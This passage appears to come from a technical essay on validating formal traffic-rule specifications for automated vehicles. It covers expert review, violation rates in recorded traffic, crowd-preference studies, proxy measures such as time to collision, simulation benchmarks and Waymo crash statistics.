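4. **Add near-misses.** Engineers take a good drive and change one thing. The car pulls over only after the ambulance has passed, or stops in the middle of a junction, or sets off again too soon.
5. **Judge without the answers.** Experts watch the drives as animations, about half of them bad, without knowing the formula's verdicts. They also describe the worst driving they think the rule would allow, and engineers test the formula on it.
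6. **Settle every mismatch.** The fault may lie in the formula, a threshold, the animation or the expert's first opinion. The team keeps the drives and verdicts, and reruns them whenever the formula changes.

A lawyer should still compare a plain-English version of the formula with the statute, because a missing exception may not show up in any of the chosen drives.

Researchers have tested only parts of this process. Saha and colleagues tested the third step with language models as the judges, as part of the system that scored 96.4%. Greenman and colleagues asked people to decide whether single traces satisfied a formula. About one in eight of the 2021 students' answers showed a misconception, while the same students got 47% of their own formulas wrong. Unlike an examiner judging an animation, those students had to understand the formula.

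Hurley and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having software generate near-misses, which are compliant traces with robustness close to zero. For following distance, this would produce a gap of 39.2 m where the rule requires 39 m, and no examiner could tell that from a violation at 38.8 m. Changing one event at a time should reveal more, though this is also untested.

Hiding the verdicts and including many bad drives are meant to counter the approval bias, but the experiments on that bias tested neither. None of these studies used driving examiners. Hurley and colleagues tested something close to asking experts to invent their own drives and found no significant improvement, so a team shouldn't rely on that step alone.

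A team can measure how well its review works by planting errors. It could remove the `G` from one formula, change an "and" to an "or" in another, and delete a time limit from a third, then count how many errors the experts' verdicts reveal.

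## Testing the specification against recorded driving and human judgement

Engineers choose or invent the drives that experts review, so the review can miss a fault in the specification that no engineer thought of. Recorded traffic contains thousands of drives that nobody picked with the rule in mind, and a team can run its formula on them and examine the ones it flags. The team can also show people two drives through the same scene, ask which is better, and check whether the specification ranks them the same way. Neither test is conclusive alone, because people often drive badly and often disagree about driving.

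### How often drivers break the formal rules

Esterle and colleagues ran their rules on recordings of dense traffic at two merging sites, one in Germany and one in China. Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways, each for several seconds, and later checked traffic at two German junctions. In *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built a monitor for six articles of Chinese traffic law and ran it on every vehicle in recordings from four motorways and four city junctions.

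| Rule | Source | How often drivers broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe distance ahead | Esterle and colleagues | About 8% of the time in Germany, 4% in China |
| Safe distance to the car behind when changing lane | Esterle and colleagues | About one lane change in four |
| Safe distance ahead | Maierhofer and colleagues | 37% of vehicles |
| Maximum speed | Maierhofer and colleagues | 22% of vehicles |
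| Stop sign | Maierhofer and colleagues | About 10% of vehicles |
| Speed, including a minimum | Yu and colleagues | 95% of vehicles |
| At least 50 m to the vehicle ahead | Yu and colleagues | 84% of vehicles |
| Not impeding others when changing lane | Yu and colleagues | 19% of vehicles |
| Traffic lights | Yu and colleagues | 10% of vehicles |
| Giving way when turning left | Yu and colleagues | 1.9% of vehicles |

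The table is weak evidence of which drivers are better. Chinese drivers have two figures for following distance, 4% and 84%, which differ mainly because the rules differ. Esterle and colleagues' safe distance shrinks as traffic slows, whereas the Chinese regulation requires 50 m at any speed below 100 km/h. The units also differ, because violations can be counted as a share of time or of vehicles. A driver who is too close for two seconds in a minute breaks the rule 3% of the time, but counts as one whole vehicle in violation.

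A violation rate also depends on how often the rule applied. Esterle and colleagues' lane-change rule applies only at the instant a car crosses the line. Violations are close to zero as a share of the whole recording, but one in four as a share of the moments when the rule applied. Every vehicle on the German motorways obeyed Maierhofer and colleagues' ban on reversing, but none tried to reverse, so the figure is no evidence that the formula would catch one that did. The stop-sign figure understates how often vehicles broke the rule, because most vehicles at those junctions never passed a stop sign. Among those that did, the share that broke the rule must have been well above 10%.

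### Deciding what a violation means

When the formula flags a drive, the driver may have driven badly, the threshold may be wrong, the formula may lack an exception, or the recording may be inaccurate or incomplete.

Esterle and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a violation rate close to 100% probably means an error in the formula. Yu and colleagues' rate of 95% is a good test of this. They blame congestion, which kept most vehicles below the minimum speed. One vehicle was travelling at 55.5 km/h, 19.7 m behind the vehicle ahead, on a road with a minimum speed of 100 km/h and a minimum gap of 50 m. Both limits come straight from the regulations, but the driver could hardly have gone faster. The formula has no exception for queues, and a lawyer would have to say whether the law has one. An examiner might well criticise the driver for following only about 1.3 seconds behind, but not for being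 under 50 m.

Sometimes a rule's threshold is the likely reason that recorded driving violates it. Yu and colleagues also calculated the RSS distance for each lane change and found that most drivers did not keep it. With their parameters, a car following another at 15 m/s needs a gap of about 52 m, compared with 30 m under the two-second rule. Esterle and colleagues found many more violations of the safe distance than an earlier study because they allowed one second for the driver to react. At 30 m/s, that second adds 30 m to the required gap.

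Maierhofer and colleagues' finding that 37% of vehicles broke the rule is harder to explain, because their parameters require only about 11 m between two cars travelling at 30 m/s. Many of these vehicles may have been closing in on slower traffic. A car travelling at 35 m/s behind a lorry at 25 m/s needs a 42 m gap under the same formula, and it counts as being in the lorry's lane until its last wheel has left. Drivers who pull out late to overtake would therefore break the rule just before they pass. An examiner might call that bad driving or might think the formula too strict, but we can't tell which is right from the published percentage.

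Gaps and errors in the recording can also produce wrong verdicts. The motorway distance rule excuses a driver for three seconds after another vehicle cuts in. If the cut-in happened just before the recording began, the data don't include it, and the formula wrongly flags the driver behind. Measurement error matters most when a rule requires something exact. The stop-sign formula allows a little movement because a stationary car can seem to creep in the tracking data. Maierhofer and colleagues report that many of the flagged drivers rolled slowly past the line, which is a real offence. Others stopped on the line or just after it, where a half-metre error in the map or the tracking could change the verdict.

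A team can sort the flagged drives in this order:

1. Count only the moments when the rule applied, and look first at any rule that nearly everybody breaks.
2. Compare the size of each violation with the measurement error. If many cars miss the limit by less than the error, the recording can't show who broke the rule.
3. Change the threshold and count again. If cutting the required stop from three seconds to one removes most of the violations, they were mainly about the three seconds, which the engineers chose. Drivers who still fail did not really stop.
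4. See what the other drivers did. Hard braking by the car behind is evidence against the driver who pulled in front.
5. Put a sample of the flagged drives through the blind review described earlier.

The German project in the proceedings edited by Borges and colleagues wrote two versions of each vague rule. These can help choose the sample, since the examiner's time is best spent on the drives that the two versions leave undecided. The project itself tested some of its rules on simulated traffic.

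Esterle and colleagues say that replaying real traffic helped them find errors in their predicates, which they corrected step by step. This is a good reason to replay traffic, but a team that keeps adjusting a rule until the violation rate looks reasonable has fitted the rule to the drivers, perhaps without noticing.

### Taking thresholds from drivers

Yu and colleagues deliberately set thresholds from recorded driving, but only where the law is vague. Chinese law forbids driving "over or on the dividing line" between lanes, but every lane change briefly requires it. They timed 1,753 complete lane changes, found that 99% of the vehicles were on the line for six seconds or less, and made six seconds the limit. This carries little risk because the limit only separates changing lanes from straddling two lanes. But about 1% of those lane changes will necessarily exceed a limit set at their 99th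 percentile, so the violation rate on the same data can't test whether the limit is right.

It's harder to put a number on the rule that a driver changing lane must not "impede" others. Yu and colleagues used two principles, "No Crashes" and "No Changes". The second means that the manoeuvre should not make another driver alter course or speed noticeably. They counted a driver behind as disturbed if they braked at more than 0.7 m/s² or drifted outside the band in which drivers normally wander within their lane. After removing unsuitable cases, they had 767 lane changes, of which 33 had clearly disturbed the driver behind. Software then looked for the straight line that best separated the two groups. Call the speed of the car changing lane minus that of the car behind Δ*v*. The required gap in metres is

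*d* = 13.6 − 3.4 Δ*v*,

with a maximum of 50 m, and no gap required if the car changing lane is more than 4 m/s faster. At equal speeds the car needs 13.6 m, and if the car behind is 5 m/s faster, it needs 30.6 m.

The chosen line missed eight violations and flagged 160 lane changes that Yu and colleagues counted as compliant. If the 33 cases of a disturbed driver are the true violations, only 25 of the 185 flagged lane changes disturbed anyone. For left turns across oncoming traffic, the same procedure gave a minimum of 3.4 seconds between the two vehicles' arrival times. The errors there were mostly of the opposite kind, with 42 missed violations and nine false alarms. Yu and colleagues want few false accusations because they designed the monitor for regulators. Experts should decide which error matters more before anyone runs the optimisation, because the answer depends on whether a flagged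 violation leads to a fine or a warning to the car's software.

Yu and colleagues argue that it is hard to persuade someone that they broke the law if most drivers do the same, especially when there is a penalty. They also consider models such as RSS too conservative for this purpose. This criticism has some merit, because other drivers will constantly cut in front of a car that leaves far more room than anyone else does.

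The main objection is that fitting a rule to human driving copies human faults into it. In the same recordings, 4.2% of the vehicles checked at traffic lights drove through on red, and nobody would relax the rule for them. Yu and colleagues don't propose that either, but common habits aren't necessarily safe where the law is vague. Following too closely usually has no consequences, so most people who do it never learn that it was a mistake. The motorway recordings total about five hours, far too little to show which gaps lead to crashes. Some of the 160 "false alarms" may have been dangerous lane changes in front of a driver who failed to react.

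A team can reduce the problem by choosing whose driving it measures. TNO's range of competent driving and Britain's draft principle on comparison data both support this. The experts should also see the whole distribution, not just the fitted number. Knowing that cars spend under six seconds on the line in 99% of lane changes helps an examiner choose a limit, though they may still prefer five seconds.

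### Taking assumptions about other drivers from data

A specification also contains assumptions about other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. In *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) learned such assumptions from recordings of cars weaving through motorway traffic. They estimated which actions people take when a collision threatens, then calculated the worst that another driver could do while still leaving the automated car a way to avoid a crash. A more cautious approach is to assume that the other driver may steer, brake or accelerate in any physically possible way, even to cause a crash deliberately.

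They divided the possible positions, headings and speeds of two cars into a grid and looked two seconds ahead. Under the worst-case assumption, 10.9% of the grid was unsafe, compared with 9.8% under the learned one. They also scored real motorway logs, where a negative score means a collision may be unavoidable under the assumption used.

| Assumption about the cars | Lowest score in the logs | Average score |
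|---|---|---|
| The other driver does the worst that is physically possible | −0.38 | 4.30 |
| The other driver does the worst within the learned limits | −0.37 | 4.42 |
| Both brake as hard as they can without steering | 0.13 | 4.96 |
| Both keep their present speed and direction | −0.01 | 4.52 |

On real traffic, the learned assumption was therefore almost as cautious as the worst-case assumption. Under the assumption that both cars brake in a straight line, every recorded moment scored as safe, which is suspicious for a log of ordinary drivers.

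The method relies on recordings of safe driving. Leung and colleagues assume that reasonable drivers never put themselves where they can't avoid a collision. A driver looking at a phone does, so the learned limits would not account for that driver unless a team added examples of dangerous driving, which the method allows.

Setting limits for the automated car and predicting other drivers therefore require different data. A team should exclude bad drivers from the data used to set the car's limits, so that the car doesn't copy them, but keep them in the data used to predict other drivers, because the car will meet them. Using a single dataset for both could produce a car that follows too closely and relies on everyone else being careful.

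### Asking people which drive is better

Recorded traffic shows how people drive, but they may prefer a drive they would not have managed themselves. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) collected opinions directly in *The Reasonable Crowd*, a study for the self-driving company Motional. They simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenes, with several drives per scene. Sixty-five people, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, watched pairs of videos and chose the more reasonable drive. Each had to report more than 20,000 miles of driving in North America and pass a test on easy pairs. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair. The researchers used a statistical model to score each drive from these answers and treated the drive with the higher score as the crowd's choice.

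Separately, experts who had not seen the data wrote 14 rules covering collisions, clearances, yielding, speed and lane keeping, and ranked them in a rulebook. The test was demanding, since the car broke four rules in an average drive and none in only about 4% of drives. The rulebook gave no preference for 118 pairs, mostly because the experts had not ranked clearance on the left against clearance on the right. It matched the crowd's choice on 78.9% of the remaining pairs. When a small decision tree trained on the data settled the 118, agreement across all pairs was 78.4%.

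The median annotator agreed with the crowd's choice 84.1% of the time, mostly departing from the majority on close pairs. A rulebook could score higher than this, up to 100% if it always sided with the majority. When Helou and colleagues compared the rulebook with the decision tree to the annotators on the same pairs, it did worse than about three-quarters of them.

Breaking the results down by how strongly the annotators agreed is more useful. On the pairs that split them almost evenly, the rulebook matched the majority 57% of the time, but little can be concluded from that. On the 763 pairs where more than 90% of the annotators chose the same drive, it matched them 87% of the time. Nearly everyone disagreed with the experts' rulebook on the remaining 100 or so pairs, and a team should watch those first.

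Helou and colleagues found several kinds of fault by looking at individual pairs:

- The required clearance from pedestrians on the pavement was probably too large. In one scene, the car changed lane to provide it, and all 14 annotators preferred the drive in which it stayed put.
- The clearance from pedestrians on the road didn't increase enough with speed. The rulebook preferred a fast drive with a slightly larger gap, but 33 of 34 annotators chose the slower one.
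- A rule was missing. Nothing required the car to give way to people on a marked crossing.
- Strict priority gave an unpopular result. All 14 annotators preferred a car that went slightly onto the wrong side of the road to one that passed far too close to a vehicle on its right, although the experts had ranked the wrong side as worse.

For the last of these, Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring small violations of a high-ranked rule, with the limit learned from data.

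The researchers also trained models to predict the crowd's choices from the same 14 violation scores. The best model, a random forest (many decision trees that vote), matched the crowd on 82.3% of pairs. But in one scene where the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, it ranked hitting the pedestrian as more reasonable. The rulebook and 29 of 34 annotators prioritized the pedestrian's safety. An overall percentage gives that mistake the same weight as one about which of two parked cars to leave more room for. A team should therefore report results for collisions separately and require the specification to get all of them right.

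The dataset covers only two small maps in sunny weather, with no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users don't react to the car. Annotators sometimes couldn't tell from the videos whether a collision had happened, and speed and comfort are hard to judge on a screen. The annotators were experienced drivers but not examiners or lawyers, and they were asked about reasonableness rather than law.

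### Tuning a rulebook to the answers

Chang and colleagues tested their grouped rulebook on the same pairs, without the groups for progress and comfort, which the dataset couldn't support.

| Method | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|
| Helou and colleagues' rulebook with a decision tree | 78.4% |
| Chang and colleagues' rulebook, untuned | 80.9% |
| The same with tuned thresholds | 81.8% |
| Random forest | 82.3% |
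| Chang and colleagues' rulebook with priorities tuned for each scene | 85.1–86.0% |

The first four results are close. Each varied by about two percentage points between repeated tests, so the random forest's lead over the untuned rulebook is weak evidence that it is better. Encouragingly, a rulebook written without this data did about as well as models trained on it.

The last row is weaker evidence than it appears. Chang and colleagues tuned the thresholds on one part of the data and tested them on another, but they report no such split for the priorities. Safety-critical rules stayed at the top, which leaves 24 possible orders for the other four groups, and an average scene has only about 18 pairs. Choosing the order that best fits those pairs and then scoring it on the same pairs would raise agreement somewhat even if the order didn't matter. The figure is also no guide to how the car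 would do in a scene that nobody has labelled. Chang and colleagues take the improvement as confirmation that people's priorities depend on context. That is plausible, but a test on unseen pairs would be better evidence.

They attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences between people. This is surely part of the cause, but the earlier rulebook also failed on about 100 pairs on which people nearly all agreed, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from the rules.

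### The same choice for a different reason

Chang and colleagues also rewrote some rules and repeated the comparison. They counted how often this changed the preferred drive and how often it changed the deciding rule, which is the highest-ranked rule on which the two drives differ.

| Version | Agreement | Changed choices | Changed deciding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.97% | – | – |
| Adds up all clearance violations instead of taking the worst | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
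| Sorts nearby vehicles by the car's heading instead of its path | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
| Checks only whether the car's centre is on the correct side of the road | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

The third version changes which vehicles count as in front, on the left or on the right. If the car is about to turn left at a junction and a van is parked straight ahead, the van is in front relative to the car's heading but on the right relative to the path the car will take. The front and side clearance rules can have different thresholds, so the change can affect how much clearance the car must leave.

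The original matched the crowd on 1,362 of 1,682 pairs and the new version on 1,373. The two versions differed more than this gain of 11 suggests, because the deciding rule changed in 251 comparisons, or 15%. Only 23 choices changed, so at least 228 comparisons gave the same answer for a different reason.

The reason matters when anyone uses the specification beyond these pairs. After a crash, an investigator would get a different explanation of the car's path from each version. A developer correcting a bad choice would adjust the front clearance under one version and the right clearance under the other. When the experts later change one threshold, two versions that agreed before can start to choose different drives. Agreement on a fixed set of pairs is not enough to tell whether a rule captures what people object to or only correlates with it.

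A team should therefore store the deciding rule with every comparison. When somebody rewrites a predicate, an examiner can take a sample of the comparisons whose deciding rule changed, say 30 of the 251. The examiner can then explain what was wrong with the worse drive in each, before seeing which rule decided the comparison under either version. The Reasonable Crowd doesn't include such explanations because its annotators only picked a video. Helou and colleagues recommend that future annotators also comment on each choice.

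The last row of the table shows the risk of changing a rule to fit one striking example. All 14 annotators excused a car that went slightly over the centre line, and a rule that checks only the car's centre would excuse it too. But across the whole dataset, that rule agreed with people less often than the original did. People may tolerate a car going slightly over the line when the alternative is squeezing past another vehicle, and object to it otherwise.

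### When the pedestrians close the gap

In one scene, several pedestrians walk close to the car. Chang and colleagues' default rulebook favours swerving or changing lane, because it ranks clearance above being predictable to others. Most annotators preferred the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the pedestrians having caused the violation by approaching the car. In response, the tuning software ranked predictability above clearance for that scene.

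The new order reproduces the annotators' choice, but it would be a poor general fix because it would also favour holding course when the car itself is drifting towards people standing still. Chang and colleagues suggest distinguishing violations that the car causes from those that others cause, much as Censi and colleagues' rulebook did for collisions. An engineer could do this by checking whose movement is shrinking the gap. If the car were stationary, only the pedestrian's movement would be shrinking it, and the clearance rule would not count a violation.

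The explanation is still a guess about what the annotators were thinking. They may have excused the car because it wasn't to blame, or they may have disliked the swerve, perhaps because it looked dangerous to other traffic. These reasons lead to different rules. A rule based on blame would let the car keep its speed whenever somebody walks towards it. If the annotators only disliked the swerve, they might have preferred a third drive in which the car stayed in its lane and slowed down, as a careful driver probably would.

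The team can find out by making that third video and another in which the car drifts towards stationary pedestrians, then asking people to compare them and give their reasons. If people prefer the car that slows, the rule could say that when a pedestrian reduces the gap, the car need not swerve but must slow enough to stop before reaching them. The team should then run the new rule on all 1,682 pairs and examine every pair where the choice or the deciding rule changed, since fixing one scene can easily break another.

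## What expert rules contain that checkable properties leave out

Replaying traffic and asking people to compare drives can show that a formula is wrong, but it's harder to notice a requirement that never became a formula. A reviewer of a finished specification should start from the experts' requirements and the law. In each sentence, the reviewer can underline the words that a predicate or time limit covers, then check the rest. For example, if the Highway Code's advice to go carefully and slowly past bus stops has become only a 15 mph limit, the reviewer would underline "slowly" but not "carefully".

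Five kinds of omission are common, and each needs a different test.

### Words that call for judgement

Some legal terms, such as "reasonable", "due care" and "appropriate", are deliberately open-ended. They require a driver to weigh the circumstances, and a court decides afterwards whether the driver did. Engineers lose the meaning of such a term when they drop the rule, name a predicate `reasonable_speed` without defining it, or choose a number that suits only some circumstances.

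*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tests in simulation whether a car obeys road signs. It covers 34 signs that impose an explicit, mandatory rule and leaves out warning and informational signs, whose meaning depends on context. This is sensible for an automatic test, since a sign warning of children near a school doesn't prescribe any single action. But a car could get full marks while ignoring every such sign.

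Leaving out open terms such as "carelessly" also loses their coverage of situations that nobody foresaw. A driver who passes a school at closing time at exactly 30 mph in a 30 mph zone breaks no numerical limit, but may still be driving carelessly. A specification allows whatever its formulas don't forbid, so it misses such cases unless someone writes a catch-all rule.

To find these omissions, a reviewer can search the source text for words and phrases such as "safe", "unnecessary" and "as soon as you can", and trace each to a formula. If the formula contains a number, the reviewer asks the experts for two scenes that need different numbers. If the specification uses the same number in both, it leaves out whatever made the experts' numbers differ.

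### Measurements that stand in for something else

Engineers can't measure danger directly, so they measure something related to it. A common choice is time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A rule might require a time to collision of at least 2 seconds.

| Scene | Time to collision | Verdict | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars 5 m apart, both at 30 m/s | Infinite | Passes | Dangerous tailgating |
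| A car 0.5 m from a wall, parking at 0.5 m/s | 1 s | Fails | Ordinary parking |
| A car at 30 m/s on a wet road, 120 m from a stationary queue | 4 s | Passes | Too late to stop |

In the first scene, the gap isn't closing, so the measure indicates no danger. But if the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² half a second later, they collide about 1.3 seconds after the front car starts braking, with a speed difference of nearly 6 m/s. In the third scene, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 127.5 m to stop.

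A stand-in can also become less useful when developers train a policy to score well on it. People who come within 2 seconds of hitting another vehicle are usually in trouble, so time to collision may pick out danger fairly well in recordings of human drivers, who weren't trying to score well on it. But a policy trained to keep that time high can do so by matching the speed of the car ahead while staying only 5 m behind it.

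The specification should state the purpose of each measurement next to its threshold. A reviewer can then ask the experts for an example of a drive that scores well but that they would fail, and one that scores badly but that they would pass. After each round of training, the team should look at the drives with the best scores as well as the worst.

### Anticipation and courtesy

Anticipation means acting on something that hasn't happened yet or that the driver can't see. Suppose a van in the next lane slows down before a crossing and blocks the view of its far side. No pedestrian is visible, so a rule about giving way to people on the crossing doesn't yet apply. A good driver slows anyway, because the van's driver probably has a reason for slowing.

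Engineers can program a car to infer some hidden objects from how other vehicles behave. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) describes one such method, from the British company Five. When another vehicle's behaviour would make sense only if something were hidden from view, the software raises its estimate of the probability that something is there. The method reduced collisions in simulation. But a specification whose predicates refer only to visible objects doesn't reward a car for anticipating hidden ones or penalise it for failing to.

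Courtesy means giving up something the driver is entitled to, such as slowing to let another car join the queue. Few rules require it, and it can cause violations. For example, Abeywickrama and colleagues cite the Highway Code's advice not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. Read literally, this advice forbids a car to pull out even when another driver has slowed to let it in.

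A reviewer can test for anticipation by playing recorded scenes to a driving examiner and noting when the examiner would first ease off the accelerator. If the examiner regularly does so a second or two before any rule applies, the specification omits whatever the examiner noticed. Missing courtesy is easier to find by watching how other people react, such as when drivers brake, sound their horns or overtake impatiently around a car that has broken no rule. One respondent to the Department for Transport warned that people may drive more aggressively around automated vehicles that seem too cautious.

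### Situations nobody listed

When the specification doesn't list a situation, no specific rule applies, although a competent driver would know that something unusual was happening. A loose horse is an example if the software has no category for horses. Unusual combinations of listed situations are easier to overlook because the specification contains a rule for each part. For example, an instruction to pass an obstacle on the left means something different when the left-hand lane is for buses only. Smirnova and colleagues' tests each target one of 34 signs, which form 561 pairs, and they acknowledge that they don't systematically test several rules at once.

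Recordings of human driving can help reviewers find some of what a specification is missing, though no reviewer can list all of it. Software can find the moments when people braked hard, swerved or stopped although no rule in the specification required it. Some of those drivers were careless or lost, but the others were responding to something that the specification lacks.

The reviewer should also check what the car must do when no specific rule applies. A default such as "slow down and keep enough room to stop" won't suit every situation, but it is better than leaving the choice entirely to the learned policy.

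### Rules that a car can satisfy by not driving

A parked car obeys almost every rule that begins with "never". A driving policy can also break fewer of these rules by moving less, even if it doesn't stay parked.

*GraphPilot* (Schmidt, Enzweiler and Valada, 2025) compared three versions of LMDrive, a driving policy built on a language model, in the CARLA simulator. An infraction score of 1 means the car committed no infractions. Route completion is the average share of each route that the car covered.

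| Version | Infraction score | Route completion | Red-light infractions | Timeouts | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 54.8% | 2.31 | 2.93 | 42.9 |
| Trained further | 0.88 | 48.2% | 0.10 | 4.31 | 41.5 |
| Trained further with scene graphs | 0.85 | 56.1% | 2.07 | 2.40 | 48.0 |

The second version looks best on infractions alone, but it covered only about 48% of its routes and ran out of time most often. Schmidt and colleagues warn that a car that makes less progress has fewer encounters in which to break a rule. Shorter drives probably don't explain the whole improvement, since this version covered only about an eighth less than the original while its red-light figure fell by 96%. But a car that waits before a junction until time runs out never passes the light, and the averages don't show how often that happened.

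The driving score, which multiplies an infraction penalty by progress on each route, doesn't reliably distinguish the first two versions. Their scores differ by less than the variation between repeated runs, although one version often runs red lights and the other often fails to arrive. A team should therefore report infractions and progress separately.

Britain's ten draft safety principles have a similar gap, since none of them requires the vehicle to make progress. The law does require an automated vehicle to be capable of travelling. That rules out a vehicle that stays parked, but one that waits two minutes at every junction might still meet the requirement.

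A missing rule about progress is the easiest omission to detect. The reviewer checks the specification against a car that never moves, then against one that drives everywhere at 5 mph. If either passes, the specification needs a progress rule with a time limit, such as requiring the car to move off within a few seconds of the junction clearing.

### Obeying the sign and arriving

Smirnova and colleagues include progress in their measure. A drive succeeds only if the car reaches its destination and the software that checks the target sign records no violation, so a parked car scores zero. They require both because when a car crashes halfway through a turn, it is impossible to tell whether it would have obeyed the sign.

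The test uses simulated copies of Moscow streets with traffic signs added, in scenes designed so that a car could rarely obey by luck. When a sign closes a road, for example, that road is the shortest way to the destination. At give-way signs, a line of cars on the main road sets off as the tested car approaches. The test contains 5,800 scenes of 29 types, and the overall score gives each type equal weight.

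The 17 planners consist of eight without explicit rules, the same eight with rules added, and one that the researchers retrained. To add the rules, they wrote software that restricts what the planner can do near a sign, for instance by braking hard before a stop line.

| Planner | Without explicit rules | With rules added |
|---|---|---|
| IDM, a programmed car-following formula | 7.2% | 76.9% |
| Four variants of IDM | 8.8–9.0% | 64.3–64.8% |
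| PPO, trained by trial and error | 3.2% | 77.4% |
| CaRL, trained by trial and error | 2.9% | 80.0% |
| PlanT-2, trained by imitation | 5.9% | 67.3% |

CaRL reached its destination in 73.7% of drives, more than any other planner without rules, but it ignored the signs and had the lowest score. This shows that a planner can learn to reach destinations without learning to obey signs. These percentages don't estimate how often such planners would break the law in ordinary traffic, because the scenes make the planner's usual behaviour illegal and nobody had given these planners the signs' rules.

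Adding the rules raised arrivals and reduced collisions for all eight planners. Smirnova and colleagues then retrained PlanT-2 on successful drives by the rule-following planners, with the signs among its inputs, and its score rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. The policy had evidently learned to use the signs, because its score fell from 72.8% to 15.4% when the researchers hid which sign was which in a sample of 580 scenes.

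Most of its remaining failures had little to do with the signs. It violated the target sign in 3.4% of drives, but in another 24.7% it obeyed the sign and didn't reach its destination. It always obeyed one sign that restricts the directions in which a car may leave a junction, yet it succeeded in only 36% of those drives, crashing in 37.5% and leaving the road in 28.5%. A specification containing only that sign's rule would have passed all of those drives.

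The results also show how collision rate can work as a stand-in for overall performance but fail for one kind of rule. Across nine planners, those with fewer collisions usually had higher overall scores (a correlation of −0.93), but collisions had almost no relation to scores on signs about which road to take (0.07). The second correlation is rough because six of the nine planners scored zero on those signs. A team that relied on low collision rates could easily have missed those failures.

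### Whether to formalise more of the law

People disagree about what to do with requirements that the formulas omit. Britain's Law Commissions consulted on three possible safety standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. When the government later proposed the first standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

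One answer is to write more formulas. The scores above support this, since planners that had ignored nearly every sign followed most of them once somebody supplied the rules. Formal rules can also influence a drive before it happens. Hawasly and colleagues describe a planner that can take road rules written in STL as constraints. One program finds a path using a simplified model of the car's motion, and a second refines it using a more realistic model. Hawasly and colleagues would like more explicit versions of rules such as the Highway Code's advice on moving back after overtaking, so that a planner could use them as constraints.

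The main objection is that each new formula needs a number or definition that the law doesn't contain, so engineers end up making law. A good reply is that a learned policy already contains such choices in its training data and weights, where no lawyer can find them. Putting a number in a formula lets lawyers see and challenge it.

A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that Smirnova and colleagues selected signs whose rules software could check, so their success is little evidence that due care can be formalised. Writing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a learned policy will follow it. Hawasly and colleagues' planner was too slow for fast traffic, so they trained a neural network to imitate it and added a quick correction to the network's path. If the correction doesn't finish in time, the path may break a rule. Formalising more of the law is worthwhile when a rule has a definite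 trigger and a definite duty, as the rules for most of these signs do. For open terms, formulas can cover the common cases, but a person still has to judge the rest.

### Whether to judge behaviour as examiners do

Driving examiners can apply a word like "reasonable" to a situation that nobody listed in advance. They notice hesitation, and they can tell whether a car slowed early because of a van or by coincidence. The Department for Transport bases its draft principles on behaviour partly because officials can test behaviour before they authorise a vehicle. It says the same list of behaviours would also help officials judge a collision afterwards.

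The time an examiner needs is a serious difficulty. At one minute per scene, watching Smirnova and colleagues' 5,800 test scenes would take about 97 hours, and the developer may release new software the following month. An automated checker can repeat the test every night. One good drive is also weaker evidence about a learned policy than about a person.

Supporters can reply that examiners don't need to watch every drive. Formulas can screen thousands of drives, and examiners can review the ones the formulas can't classify, along with a random sample of those that passed. Without the random sample, examiners would see only the drives that a formula flagged and would never discover what the formulas omit.

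### Whether to rely on crash statistics

Others would judge a driving policy by counting crashes instead of arguing about how to word its rules. This appeals to them because a crash counts whatever caused it, even if no expert imagined the situation. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with average human drivers on similar streets in the same cities, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

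An independent study supports the general picture. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) summarises research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, on about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes. The rate of all reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

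These figures are strong evidence that the cars are safer than the average human driver for people riding in them or walking near them, but much weaker evidence that the cars follow any particular rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet passes stopped buses too closely once every 10,000 miles, and that one such pass in 10,000 injures somebody. Over 271.3 million miles, the fleet would break the rule about 27,000 times and cause about three injury crashes. Waymo's percentages imply about 183 injury crashes in total, and chance alone could easily change that number by 13, so nobody would notice the extra three. A fleet can have an excellent crash record and still break a specific law repeatedly, as Waymo's cars did with stopped school buses.

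Dividing crashes by type helps only a little. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. For crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, the figures were 88 and 169. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS announcement, found that driverless vehicles were unlikely to be the striking vehicle, so inattentive people may have caused many of the 88. The cars may also sometimes brake unexpectedly, which would break a rule against unnecessary braking. An investigator would need the traces to tell these explanations apart, because the totals are consistent with both.

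The comparison has other limits, and Waymo states several of them itself. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a car is careful and competent. The totals combine many software releases, so a new release could reintroduce an old fault without changing the totals much. There aren't yet enough miles for a statistical conclusion about deaths alone. Waymo relies on a separate safety case to show that its cars are safe enough before it releases software, and doesn't present this data as proof of that.

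Crash counts also depend on judgement. IIHS researchers had to decide which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted any crash in which an airbag opened, but usually not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left. Only Waymo published its driverless mileage, so the researchers couldn't calculate a rate for any other company. A new developer with a few dozen cars, like Britain's early deployments, would have too few miles for crash statistics to replace a specification.

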